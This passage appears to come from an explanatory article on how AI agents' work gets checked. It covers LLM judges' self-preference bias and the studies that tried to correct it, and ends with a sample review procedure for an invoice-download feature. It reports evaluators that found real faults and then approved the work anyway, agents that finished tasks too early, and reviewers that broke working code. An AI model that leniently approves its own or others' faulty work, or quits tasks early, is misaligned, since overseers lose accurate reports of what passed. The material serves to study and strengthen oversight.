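| Steering with the learned direction | 42 | +2 | 61 |
| Steering with the subtracted averages | 15 | −25 | 55 |
| Further training on the panel's verdicts | 49 | +9 | 82 |

The learned direction removes nearly all the bias and about a quarter of the correct votes. Further training leaves almost half the bias, but it is the only change that doesn't make the judge less accurate. (The training drew on all three kinds of vote, so the judge may have seen some of its test cases beforehand.)

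The panel's labels are also a problem. People who reviewed 283 of its verdicts agreed with 80.2% overall, but with only 43.8% of those that marked a vote as undeserved self-preference. Steering was meant to correct these votes, yet people sided with Llama on them more often than with the panel. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which developers don't have when they rent a model over the internet.

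Milder remedies need the same two measurements. Disguising the author can remove some of a judge's correct votes for its own work, and having the judge reason before it votes can reduce favouritism while making it more confident in a wrong answer.

### Voting and statistical correction

Adding judges can also reduce bias by adding noise. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 résumés written by people before chatbots became common. Several models each wrote a new opening summary for every résumé, then chose between their summary and the person's. After adjustment for length, tone and other text features, GPT-4o had a bias of 82%, meaning it would choose its own summary 91% of the time and the person's 9%. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who had used the judge's model were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than those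 with human-written summaries.

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they instructed the judge to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text and consider only its quality. In the second, they took a majority vote of the judge and two tiny Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The last column below shows the calculated result of replacing each Llama model with a coin toss.

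| Judge | Original bias | With the instruction | With the vote | With two coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% | 41% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79% | 30% | 23% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% | 36% |

If a biased judge shares a majority vote with two coin flips, the coins disagree half the time and the judge decides. The other half of the time, the coins decide, and they are as likely to pick the person's summary as the model's. Random votes alone would therefore halve the bias, which is most of the reduction that the real panel achieved. The study reports bias after each remedy but not accuracy, so the panel may have been fairer or only more random.

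It is also unclear how much of the 82% reflects a preference for GPT-4o's own writing. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, which suggests that it favors machine-written prose in general. With human labels as the reference, none of the three judges showed significant self-preference when compared with another model. But all three tended to choose their own summaries over human-written ones, even when readers preferred the human-written ones.

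Instead of counting every vote equally, a developer can correct each judge statistically. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA* (short for Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment), did this for Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. After each comparison,

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

With K = 32 and two equally rated models, the expected result is 0.5 and a win adds 16 points. UDA uses a small neural network to adjust both K and the result, based on numerical descriptions of the two answers and of the judge's own answer to the same question. If the winning answer closely resembles the judge's, the network might set K to 12 and count the win as 0.6, which adds only 1.2 points.

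The network needs no human labels, because its training pulls each judge's ratings towards the average of ten judges. Training takes about eight hours on one consumer graphics card, once the judges have made 450,000 comparisons. On 100 new questions without UDA, the judges' ratings of themselves ranged from 21% below to 56% above the ratings other judges gave them. UDA narrowed this range to between 15% below and 4% above, and the average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.651 to 0.812.

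Zhang and colleagues then removed the judge's own answer from the network's inputs. The judges agreed with one another more closely than under the full method, but their correlation with human ratings dropped to 0.510, below its starting value. Without the human ratings, nobody would have noticed that the judges had converged on a worse ranking.

The plain average of the ten uncorrected judges did better than either version, with a correlation of 0.89. A developer who can run ten judges should probably average them, and UDA is more useful for getting a decent ranking from one. Neither approach helps when most judges share a bias, such as favoring long answers. UDA corrects rankings built from many comparisons, so it is of little use to an agent checking a single patch.

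### A fresh context

Moving the check to a new conversation can reduce self-attribution bias and takes little extra computation. In one test by Khullar and colleagues, judges were five times as likely to approve insecure code when it appeared in their own turn. In a new conversation, the model has to process the request and the code again, whereas a follow-up question in the same conversation can reuse stored computation.

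The new conversation should leave out the agent's account of its work, because Advani found that confident closing phrases mislead judges. Whether to include the original request is less obvious. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Song then planted five errors in each and had the same model review them under four conditions. F1 combines the first two figures in each row.

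| What the reviewer saw | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, only the work | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| New session, the work and the original prompt | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Original session | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Original session, after a first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The first version of the study claimed that the new session did clearly better than all three alternatives, but Song withdrew this claim after finding unverifiable records in one run. Only the gap between the first and last rows held up in later analysis, so it is better to check an output again in a new session than in the old one.

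Including the original prompt seems to have lowered the score, though the difference was not significant. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a later experiment in which withholding the requirements raised the scores of the two weaker reviewers but not the strongest. A long request may distract a reviewer from errors that are visible in the text itself. But a reviewer that hasn't seen the request can't check whether the file follows the customer filter as required, so a check for completion has to include the request.

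In all four conditions, the reviewer missed more than 70% of the planted errors. A fresh context can remove one source of leniency, but it doesn't add to the model's knowledge.

### A separate evaluator that uses the product

In a 2026 engineering report, Anthropic described a system that gives the evaluator more evidence. It builds applications over several hours, using three agents that all run Claude. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, and a generator builds the application one feature at a time. An evaluator opens the running application in a browser, clicks through it as a user would, and tests the server and database. Each criterion has a minimum score, and a feature that falls short on any of them goes back to the generator with a list of faults.

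Before writing code for a feature, the generator proposes what to build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviews the proposal until the two agree. One agreement, for a game's level editor, had 27 criteria. Fixing the criteria early makes it harder for the generator to accept whatever it happens to produce. But like self-written rubrics, this process can't catch a requirement that all three agents overlooked.

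Anthropic asked both the three-agent system and a single agent to build a tool for making retro video games. In the single agent's version, characters appeared on the screen but did not respond to the controls. The three-agent version produced a playable game, although a wall blocked part of the level, and it cost more than 20 times as much. Each system was run only once, and the larger one also had a more ambitious specification and far more computation, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the evaluator contributed.

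Separating the generator and evaluator roles was not enough to make the evaluator strict. In early runs it found real faults, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. It also tended to test superficially. Over several rounds, the engineer read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its prompt, so some of its strictness came from a person's judgement. It still missed bugs in features it had not explored thoroughly. Anthropic's argument for separating the roles is that making an independent evaluator sceptical is much easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

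When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Anthropic dropped the feature-by-feature checks and moved the evaluation to the end of the build. Building a music production program this way took about four hours and $124. The evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound. But the evaluator had become an unnecessary expense on tasks the newer model could do reliably alone.

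Other safeguards become outdated in the same way. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how restarting an agent with a clean context had stopped Claude Sonnet 4.5 from wrapping up tasks too early. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer did this, so the restarts were "dead weight". Before removing a check for this reason, a team should measure how much faulty work gets through without it, because faulty work may look just as good.

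### A reviewer from another family

Anthropic's evaluator and generator ran the same model, so they could share a mistake. A reviewer from another developer may catch it, though not necessarily because it comes from another developer. In the second of Song's two experiments, the strongest reviewer from another developer scored about as well as a fresh review by the same model. Both reviews found 41% of the errors that at least one of them found. Together, one review of each kind found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by the same model.

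That favours a mixed pair, but the pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strong outside model, so the gain may come from that model's ability. A cheaper model from the other developer did no better than a fresh review by the same model.

A second reviewer helps more when its errors are more independent of the first reviewer's. Suppose an agent gets 40 of 100 attempts right, and each of two reviewers accepts 95% of the correct work and 60% of the wrong work. One reviewer alone accepts 38 correct and 36 wrong results, so 51% of the accepted work is correct. If both must approve and their errors are independent, they accept about 36 correct and 22 wrong results, which raises the share to 63%. They also reject about four correct results instead of two. If the second reviewer always repeats the first one's verdict, the share stays at 51%.

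A reviewer that edits the work can also damage it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, reviewed and revised their own and each other's programs. Reviewing its own draft helped Codex but not Claude, perhaps because Claude, which took 86 seconds per task compared with 39 for Codex, had already checked more while writing. Some reviews broke working programs, for example by tidying code that handled a delicate boundary case. In one successful cross-model review, the reviewer only removed formatting marks that stopped the grading program from reading the code. It is safer to have the reviewer report faults and use tests to check whether a repair worked.

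### What an outside result adds

An external check can supply evidence that a different judge would still lack. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured the value of such checks in long projects. They built 280 chains of 20 requests from 140 open-source Python projects, with each request starting from the code the agent left after the previous one. Hidden tests checked the code after every request, but the ten agents never saw the results. On average, 51% of the chains ended with all the tests passing. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from working code.

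The agents relied on their own tests, which barely reduced the chance of a missed error. Asking models to review the code was little better. Models judging a finished implementation without knowing who had written it were right 53% of the time, accepting and rejecting work almost indiscriminately. Self-preference may have contributed, since it can persist when the author is hidden, but the 53% figure doesn't show how much.

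Cuadron and Gupta then told the agents whenever a request failed verification and gave them one chance to repair the code. Completion rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. The agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their failures with only this message, and between a quarter and a half when it also named the failing test. But the repairs also added 3 to 9 points to the share of chains in which a passing test later broke. An agent should therefore rerun every test after a repair, including those that passed before.

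These tests were unusually good evidence because the projects' own developers had written them for the same changes. A new feature has no such tests until somebody writes them. Even then, the tests check only the behavior they cover, and the maintainers in METR's study would not have merged about half of the pull requests that passed.

### A check for the invoice download

Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole, but the results above give some support to each part. The user has asked for a button that downloads only the invoices shown under the current filters and leaves the administrators' download unchanged.

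The agent first needs to find out what "shown" means. If 300 invoices match the filters and the page lists 50 at a time, the file could contain 300 rows or 50. Both readings are reasonable, and the agent can't tell from the code which one the user wants, so it should ask. It should not ask how the project handles a comma in a customer's name, because it can find that out from the existing download. Suppose the user answers that the file should contain all 300.

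Before the agent writes the feature, a model from another developer reads the request, the user's answer and the existing code in a new session. It lists the requirements and writes the tests. It hasn't seen the agent's plan, so it is less likely to copy a misreading from the plan. If its list differs from the agent's in a way that would change the feature, the user decides.

The tests need data on which a faulty program produces the wrong output. Suppose there are 12 invoices, of which six fall within the selected dates, four belong to the selected customer, and two meet both conditions. The correct file has two rows, but the agent's first version would produce six because it applied only the date filter. If every invoice in the test belonged to the selected customer, the broken version would pass. To check the test, the team can delete the customer filter from a finished version and confirm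 that the test fails.

A second test saves the administrators' download before the change and compares it with the one produced afterwards. Other tests download the file from an account with restricted permissions and include a customer whose name contains a comma. The agent can run all these tests but can't edit them. If it believes an expected result is wrong, it has to say so, and a person decides.

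Once the tests pass, a reviewer in another new session receives:

- the original request, word for word, and the user's answer about "shown"
- the list of requirements
- the changed code and the code around it
- the full output of the tests
- a running copy of the page

The reviewer doesn't receive the agent's explanation, its earlier verdicts or its final report. For each requirement, the reviewer answers "met", "not met" or "can't tell", and names the test result or the steps on the page that support the answer. The reviewer's instructions should include looking for faults. It doesn't edit the code, and its approval can't override a failed test.

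A human maintainer decides whether the change is small enough and fits the project, using the reviewer's comments as advice. If the reviewer answers "can't tell" on something that affects the user, the agent asks the user or reports that nobody has checked it. When a test fails, the agent is told which one, repairs the code and reruns the whole set. If two repairs fail, it stops and tells the user what still doesn't work.

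This would be excessive for a change to a button's label, but a team should test whether it is worthwhile for larger changes. It could give the reviewer 40 faulty changes by the agent's model, 40 by another model with the same kinds of fault, and 40 good ones. If the reviewer accepts 12 of the agent's faulty changes and 11 of the other model's, favouritism is not the main problem, and the team should improve its tests instead. If it accepts 12 of the agent's and only 3 of the other model's, a different reviewer may help. The 40 good changes show whether a stricter reviewer is more accurate or only rejects more.
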